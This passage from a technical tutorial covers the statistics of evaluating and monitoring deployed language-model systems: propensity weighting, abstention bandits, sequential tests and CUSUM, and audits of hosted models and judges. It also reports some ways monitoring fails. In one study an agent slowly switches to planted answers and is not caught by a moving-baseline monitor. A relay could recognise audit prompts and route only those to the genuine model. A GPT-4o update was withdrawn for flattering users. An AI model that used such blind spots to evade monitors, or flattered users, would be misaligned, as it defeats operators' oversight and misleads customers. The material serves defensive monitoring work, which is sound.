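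The variance of the estimate rises as the propensity of B falls. If B resolves a share $\mu$ of requests and always has propensity $p$, each term in the sum has variance $\mu/p-\mu^2$. With $\mu=0.8$ and 1,000 requests, the standard error is 1.3 points if all requests go to B, 8.6 points if 10% do and 28 points if 1% do. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of $n$ reduces the standard error in the 10% case from 8.6 points to about 4.

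A router that never randomises has only propensities of 0 and 1. If it never sends hard requests to B, the log has no outcomes from B on those requests to reweight, and the formula counts them all as failures by B. The trained router described earlier, which always sends the same prompt to the same model, would produce this kind of log.

Designers can prevent this by reserving some traffic for random choices. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), a router that chooses among $K$ candidates spreads a share $\epsilon$ of its probability evenly over them, so no propensity falls below $\epsilon/K$. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and two models, no weight exceeds 20. The paper also uses a doubly robust estimate, which predicts every outcome and applies the weights only to the prediction errors. When the predictions are good, these errors are small,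 so large weights distort the estimate less.

Customers also select which outcomes a company sees. If 10% of satisfied customers and 30% of dissatisfied ones leave a rating, a model that satisfies 80% of customers gets 43% negative ratings. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) used a pilot's records to estimate how likely users were to rate each turn. Given one turn with a rating and one without, its estimates ranked the rated turn higher about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weights based on such estimates correct for differences that the records capture, but not for a customer's habit of rating only when annoyed, because the records don't show the mood of people who don't rate.

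### Testing a new rule on old logs

A company can use the same weights to evaluate a new routing rule before using it. If the new rule would pick the logged model with probability $\pi(I_t\mid x_t)$, the outcome gets weight $\pi(I_t\mid x_t)/p_t$. In the log above, a rule that sends all easy requests to A and all hard ones to B matches the router's choice on 1,800 requests, each with a weight of 1.11. The opposite rule matches on 200, each with a weight of 10, so its estimate is much less precise. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows that random logging is not always enough. When the rule under test used only the ten best actions, small logs of uniformly random choices often produced estimates near zero or one.

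Weighting works best when there are only a few possible actions. If the action is a text, as when a company compares two versions of a model, the weight is the ratio of the probabilities the two versions give the whole answer. *OTROPE* (2026) points out that each of these probabilities is a product over tokens, so small differences accumulate. If the new version gives each token a probability just 2% higher, an answer of 200 tokens gets a weight of about 52. Many APIs don't return these probabilities.

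*The Replay Gap* (2026) examines another difficulty, which arises with agents. If a router switches models halfway through a task, the new model takes different steps and reaches situations that the log doesn't contain. Replaying the logged steps therefore evaluates the new model in situations it would not have reached.

Running the new model on old prompts is often easier. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that generating text is cheap and trustworthy grading is the main expense. Fresh answers remove the need for weights on text, but they can't show how customers would have replied.

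None of this corrects for drift since the log was collected. Propensities describe how the router chose, and the weighted average estimates how B performed during collection. If B resolved 80% of requests then and an unannounced update has since lowered its rate to 60%, the estimate stays near 80% even with perfect propensities. More data from before the update would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 60%.

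A change in the mix of requests is easier to handle. Liu (2026), in *Leveraging Structural Uncertainty for Decision Making*, multiplies the propensity weight by the same likelihood ratio that reweights calibration questions in conformal prediction. If hard requests now make up 80% of traffic, the correction lowers B's estimate from 75% to 66%. Across 1,260 experimental conditions, methods that corrected for both the new rule and the new request mix did best when the combined ratio was known, but methods that corrected only for the new rule did better when the ratio had to be estimated. Like any such reweighting, this doesn't help if the model itself has changed.

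### ExAUL: learning when to abstain from ratings

An assistant that abstains when its confidence is below a threshold has to learn that threshold from the answers it gave under earlier ones. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, treat each threshold as an arm, the bandit term for an action. Their method, ExAUL, uses 1,000 thresholds evenly spaced from 0 to 1. The language model drafts an answer to each question, and the draft receives a confidence score, usually based on how well five other sampled answers agree with it. ExAUL draws a threshold at random, favouring those with low past losses, and gives the answer if its score reaches the threshold.

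The loss combines abstention and error:

$$\ell=\frac{a+\lambda d}{1+\lambda},\qquad \lambda=\sqrt T .$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the assistant abstains and 0 if it answers, and $d$ is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a correct answer and the target error rate $\alpha$ for an abstention. With 30,000 questions and a 10% target, the loss is 0 for a correct answer, 0.105 for an abstention and 0.994 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has the lower expected loss only when the chance of error is below about 10.6%.

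Low regret on this loss implies a limit on errors. Let $N$ be the number of answers given and $V_T$ the number of wrong ones minus $\alpha N$, the excess over the target. The total of $a$ is then $T-N$, and the total of $d$ is $V_T+\alpha T$. One available threshold is 1, which no confidence score reaches, so it always abstains and has a total loss of $T(1+\lambda\alpha)/(1+\lambda)$. ExAUL's loss can exceed this by at most its regret:

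$$(T-N)+\lambda(V_T+\alpha T)-T(1+\lambda\alpha)\le(1+\lambda)\,\mathrm{Reg}_T .$$

Rearranging gives the lemma of Lee and colleagues,

$$V_T\le\frac{N}{\lambda}+\left(1+\frac1\lambda\right)\mathrm{Reg}_T .$$

Any bandit method whose regret grows like $\sqrt T$ therefore keeps excess errors to the same order. Ordinary regret can be a poor standard when customers react to the assistant's past behaviour, but the argument still holds because always abstaining incurs the same loss whatever they do.

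ExAUL can use a single rating to evaluate many thresholds. Suppose the assistant gives an answer with a confidence of 0.62 and the customer clicks thumbs-down. Every threshold up to 0.62 would have let the same answer through, so the rating determines the loss for all of them. Lee and colleagues call this feedback unlocking. If the assistant abstains instead, ExAUL updates every threshold above 0.62 with the loss for abstaining, but it gets no information about whether the answer was right.

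ExAUL then applies a form of inverse-propensity weighting. It divides the loss by the probability of drawing any threshold in the group, after adding a small constant to that probability to limit the weights. If the thresholds up to 0.62 have a total probability of 40%, the weight is about 2.5. A method that updated only the drawn threshold, which might have a probability of 0.1%, could need a weight of nearly 1,000.

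For $H$ thresholds, unlocking lowers the regret from order $\sqrt{TH\ln H}$ to order $\sqrt{T\ln H}$. With 30,000 questions and 1,000 thresholds, the bound without unlocking exceeds 40,000, which is more than the number of questions. With unlocking, excess errors stay below about 2,250 with 95% probability. If the assistant answers every question, its error rate is then at most 7.5 points above the target. But this bound on the number of excess errors barely shrinks when the assistant answers fewer questions. If it answers only 3,000, the same calculation allows an error rate up to 70 points above the target.

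In the stochastic experiments, questions came from one fixed distribution. The table shows the share of given answers that were wrong; the target was 20%. The 30,000 questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries.

| Method | GPT-5.4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Bandit method without unlocking | 24.6% | 34.4% |
| ExAUL | 18.1% | 19.9% |
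| Full feedback on every question | 16.6% | 17.2% |

Stricter targets were harder to meet with GPT-5.4. It gave the maximum confidence score to its answers on 44.5% of these questions, and 14.8% of those answers were wrong. No threshold can separate answers with identical scores, so for targets below 14.8% ExAUL moved towards always abstaining. The error rate among its few remaining answers exceeded the target, although the number of excess errors stayed under control.

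To test distribution shift, Lee and colleagues combined Natural Questions with TriviaQA, an easier quiz dataset. When the stream switched from the easier to the harder questions, errors rose sharply without unlocking, while ExAUL kept them under control. In longer mixed streams of 60,000 questions, with a target error rate of 10%, 7.0% of GPT-5.4's answers were wrong when a fifth of the questions came from the harder set, and 13.8% were wrong when four-fifths did. In every mix, the error rate was roughly 16–21% on the harder set and 5–7% on the easier one. The bound allows this gap because it covers only the stream as a whole.

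In the interactive test, one model asked GPT-5.4 questions about a passage, moving to a new passage after at most ten turns, and another model rated the answers. After 15,000 questions, ExAUL's error rate was about 11%, slightly above the 10% target. Without abstention, the error rate was about 19%. In the adversarial test, a model saw the assistant's past decisions and chose questions to make it fail. At first it asked only hard questions, which led ExAUL to abstain more. It then mixed in easy questions on which GPT-5.4 had low confidence, but the error rate stayed below the 20% target. This adversary was weaker than the one in the theorem because it did not know the algorithm or how ExAUL scored confidence.

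In the experiments, a model rated every answer, which is an important difference from customer service. If most customers leave no rating, ExAUL as tested cannot learn from the unrated answers.

### What other methods need to observe

*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* presents a recent method for building prediction sets from a different kind of partial feedback. The system sees the correct answer only if its prediction set contains it. When it does, the system can calculate how every threshold would have performed. After a miss, the feedback shows only that every smaller set would have missed too.

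Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback*, assume less feedback. The system picks a subset of options and observes only the subset's cost and whether it contained a successful option. Their example is a ride-sharing platform deciding which drivers to notify. Similarly, an assistant that suggests several help pages might learn whether the customer's problem went away, but not which other pages would have worked.

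Their method penalizes failure and adjusts the penalty with the update from adaptive conformal inference, raising it after each failure and lowering it after each success. If the penalty gets too high, the system chooses every option, which always succeeds. If it falls to zero or below, the system chooses none. The method lets the penalty move past these limits because clipping it would erase part of the running record of failures, and the success rate could then stay away from the target. The guarantee on the success rate holds for any sequence, but the guarantee on cost requires i.i.d. data. Because it gets less feedback, a system that chooses among score thresholds has an excess cost that grows like $T^{2/3}$, compared with $\sqrt T$ for methods that see the correct answer whenever the set contains it.

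*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* goes further and assumes that the system never learns how any of its predictions turned out. In each round, it either predicts or asks for the correct answer, much like an assistant that finds out the right answer only when it hands a question to staff. The method asks at random in a share $T^{-1/3}$ of the $T$ rounds, or about 2,150 times in 100,000, and gives what it learns a weight of about 46. With 100 thresholds, expected coverage is at most about 11 points below a level the operator sets, even if every request for an answer counts as a miss. The guarantee is loose, and it requires data fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover customers who react to the assistant. Asking at random still matters, because if staff see only questions on which the assistant has low confidence, nobody checks its confident mistakes.

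| Method | What the system observes | Data the error guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| ExAUL | A rating of each answer it gives | Any sequence, including reactions to past choices |
| Semi-bandit method | The correct answer, if the set contains it | Any sequence, including reactions to past choices |
| Gollapudi and colleagues' method | Success and cost of the chosen subset | Any sequence |
| Predict-or-ask method | The correct answer, only when it asks | Any sequence fixed in advance |

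Sometimes feedback is missing. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) makes predictions for one unit, such as a customer, using outcomes from other units and whatever feedback arrives from that unit. The method records whether each outcome arrived, so it does not treat a missing outcome as zero.

### When outcomes arrive late

That record is just as useful when feedback is late. Suppose 30% of failures are reported on the same day and the rest within ten days. If the router counts every request without a reported failure as a success, a new model that fails on 20% of requests appears to fail on 6% on its first day. The new model then looks better than an old model with a true failure rate of 15%, so the router sends it more traffic.

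Waiting for the final outcome avoids this bias but slows learning. At 100 requests a day, a ten-day delay means the router makes 1,000 more decisions before it receives the result of the first. It may send all of those requests to the worse model because it doesn't yet have the evidence to switch. If that model's resolution rate is five percentage points lower, the delay results in up to 50 fewer resolved requests. This loss occurs only once if the models stay the same, but it recurs after every change.

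Delay can do more harm to an error-rate guarantee. With a 10% target, the adaptive update from the previous section can make up to 900 additional errors while 1,000 results are outstanding, because it can't correct for errors that haven't been reported yet. Over 10,000 questions, this raises the worst-case error rate from about 10% to 19%.

### Automated judges and corrupted ratings

Many companies fill the gaps with an automated judge, a language model that grades answers. A good judge is expensive too, so Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, study a router that can buy only $m$ grades for $T$ requests. For $K$ models and $d$ features, their method has regret of order

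$$dT\sqrt{K/m},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Grading one request in 100 instead of all of them multiplies this bound by ten. The router may grade past requests, and it picks those that add most to what it knows. A router that graded only the current request at fixed intervals could learn nothing useful if those requests happened to differ from the rest. The theory assumes that errors in the grades are independent of one another, which is often untrue of a single judge.

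A small number of trusted grades can correct a judge's average. Suppose a judge approves 85% of 10,000 answers. Staff grade a random 400 of them and approve 78%, while the judge approves 86% of the same 400. Subtracting this eight-point difference from the judge's 85% gives an estimate of 77%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, is one of the baselines that *OTROPE* discusses. If staff and judge disagree on 12% of answers, the sample of 400 contributes a standard error of about 1.7 points. The correction may not carry over to another model, for example if the judge overrates long answers and only one of the models writes them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* therefore collects some trusted grades in every setting where a company wants to use the judge.

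Ratings can also be false, through carelessness or on purpose. Let $C$ be the total corruption, found by taking the largest change to any model's reward on each request and adding these up. Corruption can shift the router's total reward by at most $C$ and the best model's total by at most $C$. A method with regret of at most $R_T$ on the ratings it sees therefore has a true regret of at most

$$R_T+2C .$$

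If a rival firm plants 500 false ratings and then stops, at most 1,000 resolutions are lost, and the average loss per request shrinks as traffic continues. If 2% of ratings are false indefinitely, $C$ grows in proportion to $T$, and the bound allows a constant loss of four resolutions per 100 requests.

This bound applies to methods designed for arbitrary rewards. The upper confidence bound rule can be much more fragile, because it stops trying a model that seems poor. A few false ratings early on can make the best model look bad, and the router then collects few genuine ratings to correct the error. When false ratings come from a limited number of accounts, finding those accounts helps. In *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision Making*, Wang (2025) develops methods that learn which users behave alike and use this to detect malicious users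 while the system runs.

Lee and colleagues tested ExAUL by flipping ratings at random, again with a 20% target. With up to 10% of ratings flipped, the true error rate exceeded the target by at most 0.8 points. With 20% flipped, it exceeded the target by at most 2.9 points. For GPT-5.4, turning 20% of the positive ratings into negative ones raised the error rate from 18.1% to 22.4%, although more negative ratings should make a system more cautious. A likely reason is that the flipped ratings make about 32% of the maximum-confidence answers look wrong, so ExAUL declines almost every question and a few early mistakes dominate the error rate.

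Random errors in feedback don't always cancel out. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) considers the adaptive update when reports of hits and misses may be wrong. The update steers the reported miss rate to its target. If customers report only half of all misses and the system counts the rest as hits, a 10% target produces a true miss rate of about 20%. If 5% of all reports flip at random, the true rate settles at about 5.6%, because hits outnumber misses and so more hits are reported as misses than the reverse. The prediction sets are then larger than needed.

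An error shared by all ratings is worse, because more data make the system more confident in the wrong conclusion. Suppose model A resolves 76% of requests and model B 80%, but the judge overrates A by five points, so A appears to resolve 81%. After 100 grades for each model, A looks better 57% of the time. After 10,000 grades for each, it does so 96% of the time. The average of $n$ grades has an expected squared error of

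$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

where $b$ is the shared error and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the independent errors. Collecting more grades shrinks only the second term. If the judge overrates both models equally, the ranking survives, but a guarantee that at most 10% of answers are wrong does not. Lee and colleagues' judge agreed with people on about 92% of a sample of answers from Natural Questions, so its disagreement rate of 8% was larger than the 5% error target in some of their other tests. Their reported error rates rely on the same judge and would not reveal a bias it has throughout.

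## Tests and alarms that run while the system is in use

A company that collects grades every day usually checks them every day, perhaps to compare two model versions on live traffic or to confirm that the current version still makes few mistakes. In both cases it can act as soon as the results look convincing, but ordinary statistical tests don't account for decisions timed this way.

### Looking more than once

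A test at the 5% level finds a difference between two identical versions 5% of the time when run once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Medical statisticians long ago calculated how this rate changes with repeated tests as data accumulate. These figures, from *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, assume equally spaced tests.

| Number of looks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
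|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false positive | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 37% | 53% |

Five separate experiments, each tested at the 5% level on fresh data, would have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing a single experiment five times as data accumulate gives a lower chance because each test reuses the earlier data, but the chance keeps rising with more tests and reaches 100% if testing never stops.

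Suppose a company splits traffic between an old model and a new one that is equally good. It tests the difference every evening for ten days and stops as soon as the result is significant. It will falsely find a winner 19% of the time. In half of those cases the winner will be the new model, so the company will launch a pointless update in about one of every ten such tests.

Trial statisticians responded by using a stricter test each time they looked at the data. With ten planned looks, a threshold of 1.07% per look brings the overall false-positive rate back to 5%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. This suits a trial whose committee reviews the data on a timetable, but a dashboard that refreshes after every request needs a test that stays valid however many times the data are checked.

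### Betting against a hypothesis

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys tests that can run while a system is in use. These tests measure the evidence against a hypothesis by how much money a gambler could make by betting against it at fair odds.

Take the hypothesis that an assistant's error rate is at most 5%, and a gambler who starts with one unit of wealth and bets that the rate is 10%. After each request, the wealth is multiplied by how much more likely the outcome is at 10% than at 5%:

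$$W_t = W_{t-1}\times\begin{cases}0.10/0.05 = 2 & \text{after an error}\\ 0.90/0.95\approx 0.947 & \text{after a success.}\end{cases}$$

If the true rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is $0.05\times 2+0.95\times 0.947=1$, so the game is fair. If the rate is lower, the gambler loses on average. Wealth of this kind is an e-process, and Ville's inequality limits how far it can rise when the hypothesis is true:

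$$\mathbb{P}\big(W_t\ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t\big)\le\alpha .$$

With $\alpha=0.05$, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever turning one unit into 20, however long the game lasts. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. The game is fair or worse, so average final wealth is at most 1. If more than 5% of runs reached 20, those runs alone would push the average above 1.

The company can therefore check the wealth after every request and raise an alarm at 20. If the true error rate is 10%, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

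$$0.1\ln 2+0.9\ln 0.947\approx 0.0207$$

per request. Reaching $\ln 20\approx 3.0$ then takes about 145 requests. The actual number varies widely, with a standard deviation of roughly 130.

The argument holds even if requests depend on each other, as long as the chance of an error, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds 5%. Customers can react to earlier answers in any way that keeps the chance within that limit. Errors that cluster within conversations can push the chance above 5%. If one wrong answer raises the chance of another to 50%, the gambler can win even when the long-run error rate is 5%. Betting once per conversation instead of once per answer avoids this.

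The choice of bet affects how quickly the test detects a problem, but not its validity. With a bet on 10%, wealth in a typical run shrinks whenever the true rate is below about 7.2%, so an assistant with a 6% error rate could run for months without an alarm. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) similarly notes that evidence stalls when drift goes in an unexpected direction. Splitting the wealth between bets reduces this risk. With half on 10% and half on 6%, an alarm at a true rate of 10% takes about 34 requests longer, but a true rate of 6% also eventually triggers one, after about 3,700 requests.

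Betting against many hypotheses at once also gives a running estimate of the error rate. The company opens a separate bet against every possible error rate and discards a rate when the wealth from betting against it reaches 20. The remaining rates form a confidence sequence. If the true rate is constant, there is at least a 95% probability that the sequence contains it at every moment. To compare two model versions, the company can track a confidence sequence for the difference in their success rates and stop whenever the sequence excludes zero. Being able to stop at any time requires more data. Even at the sample size that suits it best, one common design gives an interval about 1.5 times as wide as the ordinary 95% interval, so it needs more than twice as many requests to match the ordinary precision.

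The same approach can work inside a single answer. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a monitor that applies a betting test to the scores of a verifier, a model that estimates at each step whether an unfinished answer will be correct. If the score distributions for good and bad answers are known, Ville's inequality guarantees that the false alarm rate stays below a chosen limit. Setting the threshold from past examples catches more bad answers, but the guarantee can fail if those examples happen to be unrepresentative.

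### Detecting a change that comes late

The gambler is slow to notice a late change. While the error rate is 5%, wealth in a typical run shrinks by about 1.7% per request, although a few very lucky runs keep the average at 1. After 1,000 requests, the typical gambler has about 0.00000006 units left. If the error rate then jumps to 10%, the gambler must first recover these losses, so an alarm takes about 950 requests instead of the 145 it would take starting from 1 unit.

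Engineers meet the same difficulty in radio signals. As *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026) explains, negative evidence that has built up before a change delays detection, and the cumulative sum method, CUSUM, prevents this by resetting the evidence to zero whenever it becomes negative. Let $p_0(x)$ and $p_1(x)$ be the probabilities of an outcome $x$ before and after the change. After request $t$, with outcome $x_t$, the statistic is

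$$S_t=\max\big(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln p_1(x_t)-\ln p_0(x_t)\big),$$

and the alarm goes off when it first reaches a threshold $h$.

In the example, each error adds 0.693 and each success subtracts 0.054. $S_t$ is never below zero when trouble starts, no matter how long the assistant has worked well.

Each reset also gives chance another opportunity, so CUSUM guarantees only a long average wait for a false alarm: a threshold of $h=\ln\gamma$ makes the average time to a false alarm at least $\gamma$ requests. The delay after a real change is about

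$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{D},$$

where $D$ is the average evidence per request after the change, here 0.0207. A theorem of Lorden, which Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applies to language models, shows that no detector can do better than this for large $\gamma$.

| Average wait for a false alarm, at least | Threshold $h$ | Delay after a rise from 5% to 10% | Extra errors during the delay |
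|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 requests | 6.9 | 334 requests | 17 |
| 10,000 requests | 9.2 | 446 requests | 22 |
| 100,000 requests | 11.5 | 557 requests | 28 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 110 requests of delay. Small changes lengthen the delay much more. A rise from 5% to 6% provides about a twentieth as much evidence per request, so if false alarms are 10,000 requests apart on average, even a detector designed for exactly that rise takes about 9,300 requests to detect it.

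Confidence sequences can also detect changes. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) monitors loan-risk models using confidence sequences that start in different months, and raises an alarm in the first month when no single value lies in all of them. At a 5% error level, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 20 months.

In practice, delays can be far longer than the theoretical minimum. Itkin treated the start of a hallucination, a passage of invented content, as the change to detect. The tests used 2,700 generated texts, of which 943 contained hallucinations, and allowed an average of one false alarm per 100 faithful tokens. The theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens to flag the hallucinations they caught, but every detector missed more than two-thirds of the starts, and the delay including misses was 56 to 66 tokens. Even these results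 required allowing about one false alarm per faithful text, since the texts averaged about 120 tokens. Itkin attributes most of the gap between the actual and minimum delays to the learned score, which used less than a quarter of the evidence in the data.

### Changes in hosted models

A company that rents its model from a host can test the model without waiting for customers to grade the answers. If it sends the same prompts every day, a lasting shift in the answers must come from the model or the host's software. The surveys of hosted models described earlier used two such tests.

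The cheaper method sends the model the prompt "x" and records the probabilities for the first token of its answer. Chauvin and colleagues compared each day's 24 hourly readings with the previous day's and counted a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring costs about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for repeating a set of 100 algebra questions. In laboratory tests on 290 slightly altered models, the method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the algebra questions. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on the OpenRouter gateway returned these probabilities.

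For endpoints that return only text, Chauvin and colleagues searched for prompts on which two first tokens tie for the highest probability. At temperature zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it alternates between the two. Even a tiny change in the weights breaks the tie and stops the alternation. An unchanged model still gives the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time, so the test sends 15 short requests, three for each of five prompts. The chance that an unchanged model shows no alternation on any of the five is only about 0.1%. The test separated changed from unchanged models about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for the next-best text-only method at a similar cost. Suitable prompts were found on 78% of endpoints. When they monitored live endpoints daily, Chauvin and colleagues counted only changes that lasted at least four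 days, which excluded brief disturbances but delayed any alarm.

Some companies buy access to language models through a relay, a reseller that passes requests on to other providers and could secretly substitute a cheaper model. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) test for this by asking the relay to pick a number, letter or colour at random. Models differ in which answers they give most often, so the test compares the relay's choices with 1,000 stored answers per question from the genuine model. They tried all 240 ordered pairs of 16 current models. For the four models they studied in detail, an audit of 250 requests was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost between $0.003 and $0.048. With 50 requests, accuracy was about 98% for one of the four and 92% for another.

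The audit is a single test at the 5% level, so a company that ran it every day against an honest relay could expect about 18 false accusations a year. A dishonest relay might also recognise the audit's questions and send only those to the genuine model.

None of these tests shows whether answers got better or worse. A change in a system prompt can make an honest relay fail the audit. Chauvin and colleagues recommend investigating further when their probability test raises an alarm. A few hundred archived questions with known answers would be enough to reveal a large drop in quality.

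### When the score itself changes

Monitoring quality directly requires labels, and the delays above count only labelled requests. If staff check five answers a day, the 145 requests in the betting example take 29 days to label. An automated judge can grade every answer, but its provider can change it too, and a harsher judge would make the assistant look worse even if its answers were still good.

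Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses anchors to tell whether the judge or the assistant has changed. The anchors are 200 old answers with fixed human grades. After every fifth new item, the current judge grades one anchor again. Changes in the assistant cannot affect these old answers, so if the gap between the judge's grades and the human grades changes, the judge must have changed. One e-process monitors this gap and another monitors the assistant.

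Li tested the method on two collections of graded answers, one of general requests and one of summaries, with streams of 1,200 items and 60 runs per setting. In one experiment with no real change, a conventional test that re-examined a rolling window at the 5% level after each new anchor grade raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs on general requests and 67% of those on summaries, compared with 3% for the e-process.

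Li then replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average grades by at most 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. The table compares the e-process with a calibrated version of the Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM.

| Detector | False alarms, general requests | Lenient judge detected, general requests | Lenient judge detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-process | 3% | 97% | 83% |
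| Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 40% |

The e-process took about 500 items to detect this small change. A stricter grading prompt was a harder test of attribution, because it lowered the grades and could make the assistant seem worse. Li's rule attributes the change to the judge if the anchor alarm comes before the other alarm or within 300 items after it. The rule was right in 110 of 120 runs on general requests. The method fails with too few anchors. With 50 anchors and one check every 20 items, it attributed a simulated change of judge to the assistant in 48 of 60 runs. The full set-up cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge grade everything. It missed 19 of 60 real drops in quality on general requests and four of 60 on summaries. The human grades also need replacing when the right answer changes, for example after a new refund policy.

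Even a perfect judge grades only the qualities named in its instructions. For instance, a GPT-4o update did better in OpenAI's live A/B tests, but the company soon withdrew it for flattering users. An average over all traffic can also hide a decline in one part of it. In Li's experiments, a single test over all topics never detected a mild drop confined to one topic, while separate tests for each topic did.

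Testing each topic separately leads to more false alarms or slower detection. With 20 topics and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 64%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, each topic's wealth must reach 400 instead of 20 before an alarm is raised. If a topic's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, this takes about 290 requests on that topic. A company with 100 requests a day, spread evenly over the 20 topics, would wait about 58 days.

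### Harmless changes and lost baselines

Many alarms correctly detect a change in the data but are useless because the change is harmless. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If more young adults arrive at the hospital, the mix of patients changes, but the model already predicts well for this group, and its members are at low risk.

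A standard conformal test martingale would eventually raise an alarm. It ranks each new case's score among the earlier ones and converts the rank to a number $p$ between 0 and 1, with small values for unusually high scores. Under exchangeability, every value of $p$ is equally likely. The gambler bets against this, for instance by multiplying wealth by $1-(p-0.5)$, which increases wealth when unusually high scores become more common. A case with $p=0.05$ multiplies wealth by 1.45, and one with $p=0.95$ by 0.55. Ville's inequality applies as before.

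Prinster and colleagues weight the earlier cases by how common similar ones have become, as in conformal prediction under covariate shift. A mild change in the mix of patients then does not make the new scores look unusual. A second test monitors only the inputs. If both tests detect a change, the new patients probably differ too much from earlier ones for weighting to work. If only the main test does, the relation between symptoms and illness has probably changed, for example because a new strain affects children severely. The false-alarm guarantee is exact only if the weights are correct, and estimating them from customers' messages would be harder than from patients' ages.

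A system that keeps learning has no fixed normal behaviour for an alarm to compare against. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that exchanged answers to 50 questions, ten of which had answers that changed over time. Their chart summarised the agents' behaviour in one number and raised an alarm when that number left a band around its baseline. With a baseline fixed early in the run, the chart repeatedly flagged ordinary learning. A baseline that moved with the last 200 steps avoided these false alarms, and the chart still gave a clear alarm when one agent switched to planted answers within ten steps. But when the agent made the switch gradually over 800 steps, the baseline adapted to the sabotage, and the number stayed mostly within the band while the other agents' accuracy declined.

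Helm and colleagues prove that once a moving baseline's window contains only data from after a lasting shift, alarms are no more likely than they were before the shift. CUSUM has the same weakness if its baseline moves. For example, suppose a customer service system's error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a week and the baseline is the average of the last four weeks. After a year the rate is about five points higher, but the baseline has never been more than about 0.3 points behind. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can accept all legitimate learning and still detect every slow attack. Keeping a fixed set of test questions alongside the moving baseline would help detect slow changes in the model, but not slow changes in what customers ask.

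Baselines can be hard to find even within one conversation. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the best detector in one experiment caught only 6.7% of changes at a 5% false-alarm rate, barely better than chance. In another experiment, the conversations meant as a stable comparison deteriorated on their own. For one measure, most configurations had no threshold that met the 5% false-alarm target.

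### After an alarm

Xie lists recalibration, a fallback, an audit, human review, and switching off one feature as possible responses to an alarm. For the customer-service assistant, handing more questions to staff is a sensible first step because it limits the damage and produces fresh labels. Meanwhile, engineers can check the anchors and the fixed test prompts to find out whether the judge, the model or the questions changed.

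Xie also argues that engineers may have to suspend old calibration guarantees until they have rebuilt them. The conformal threshold was set from earlier scores, on the assumption that new scores would rank among them at random. An alarm on the new scores is evidence that they no longer do. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) measured the effect of keeping the old threshold when a model with 0.5 billion parameters replaced one with 1.5 billion. The target miss rate was 10%, but the old model's threshold gave 16.4%, while a threshold based on fresh scores from the new model gave 9.9%. The adaptive conformal update can keep running, since its long-run guarantee assumes nothing about the data, but its next few prediction sets may still be badly wrong.

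Recalibration needs data from after the change, which began some time before the alarm. A standard estimate of when it began is the last time the CUSUM was zero. The requests between then and the alarm help with diagnosis, but they make a poor calibration set. The alarm went off because they contained many errors, so they tend to overstate the new error rate. Labels collected after the alarm don't have this bias. With fewer than nine of them, a 90% conformal set has to include every option, so the assistant should not answer on its own.

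The monitor also needs a new baseline, and each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. If each of ten restarts has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one can reach 40%. A company can avoid this increase by dividing one overall false-alarm budget among the restarts, or by carrying the monitor's wealth (its accumulated evidence) through every recalibration. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* tested the second approach over 100 recalibrations and found a false-alarm rate of 4.9%, against a limit of 10%.

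## Retraining on data the model has shaped

After an alarm, a company may also retrain its model on recent data. That works well for an external shift, such as a new refund policy. But if the model's own predictions caused the shift, the retrained model will make different predictions, and the data will change again.

Suppose a small model predicts how likely staff are to resolve each support ticket, and staff put more effort into tickets with high predictions. Staff then resolve more of those tickets than they would have without the model, so its predictions partly cause the outcomes it is retrained on. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed the standard theory of such feedback loops.

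### Stable models and good models

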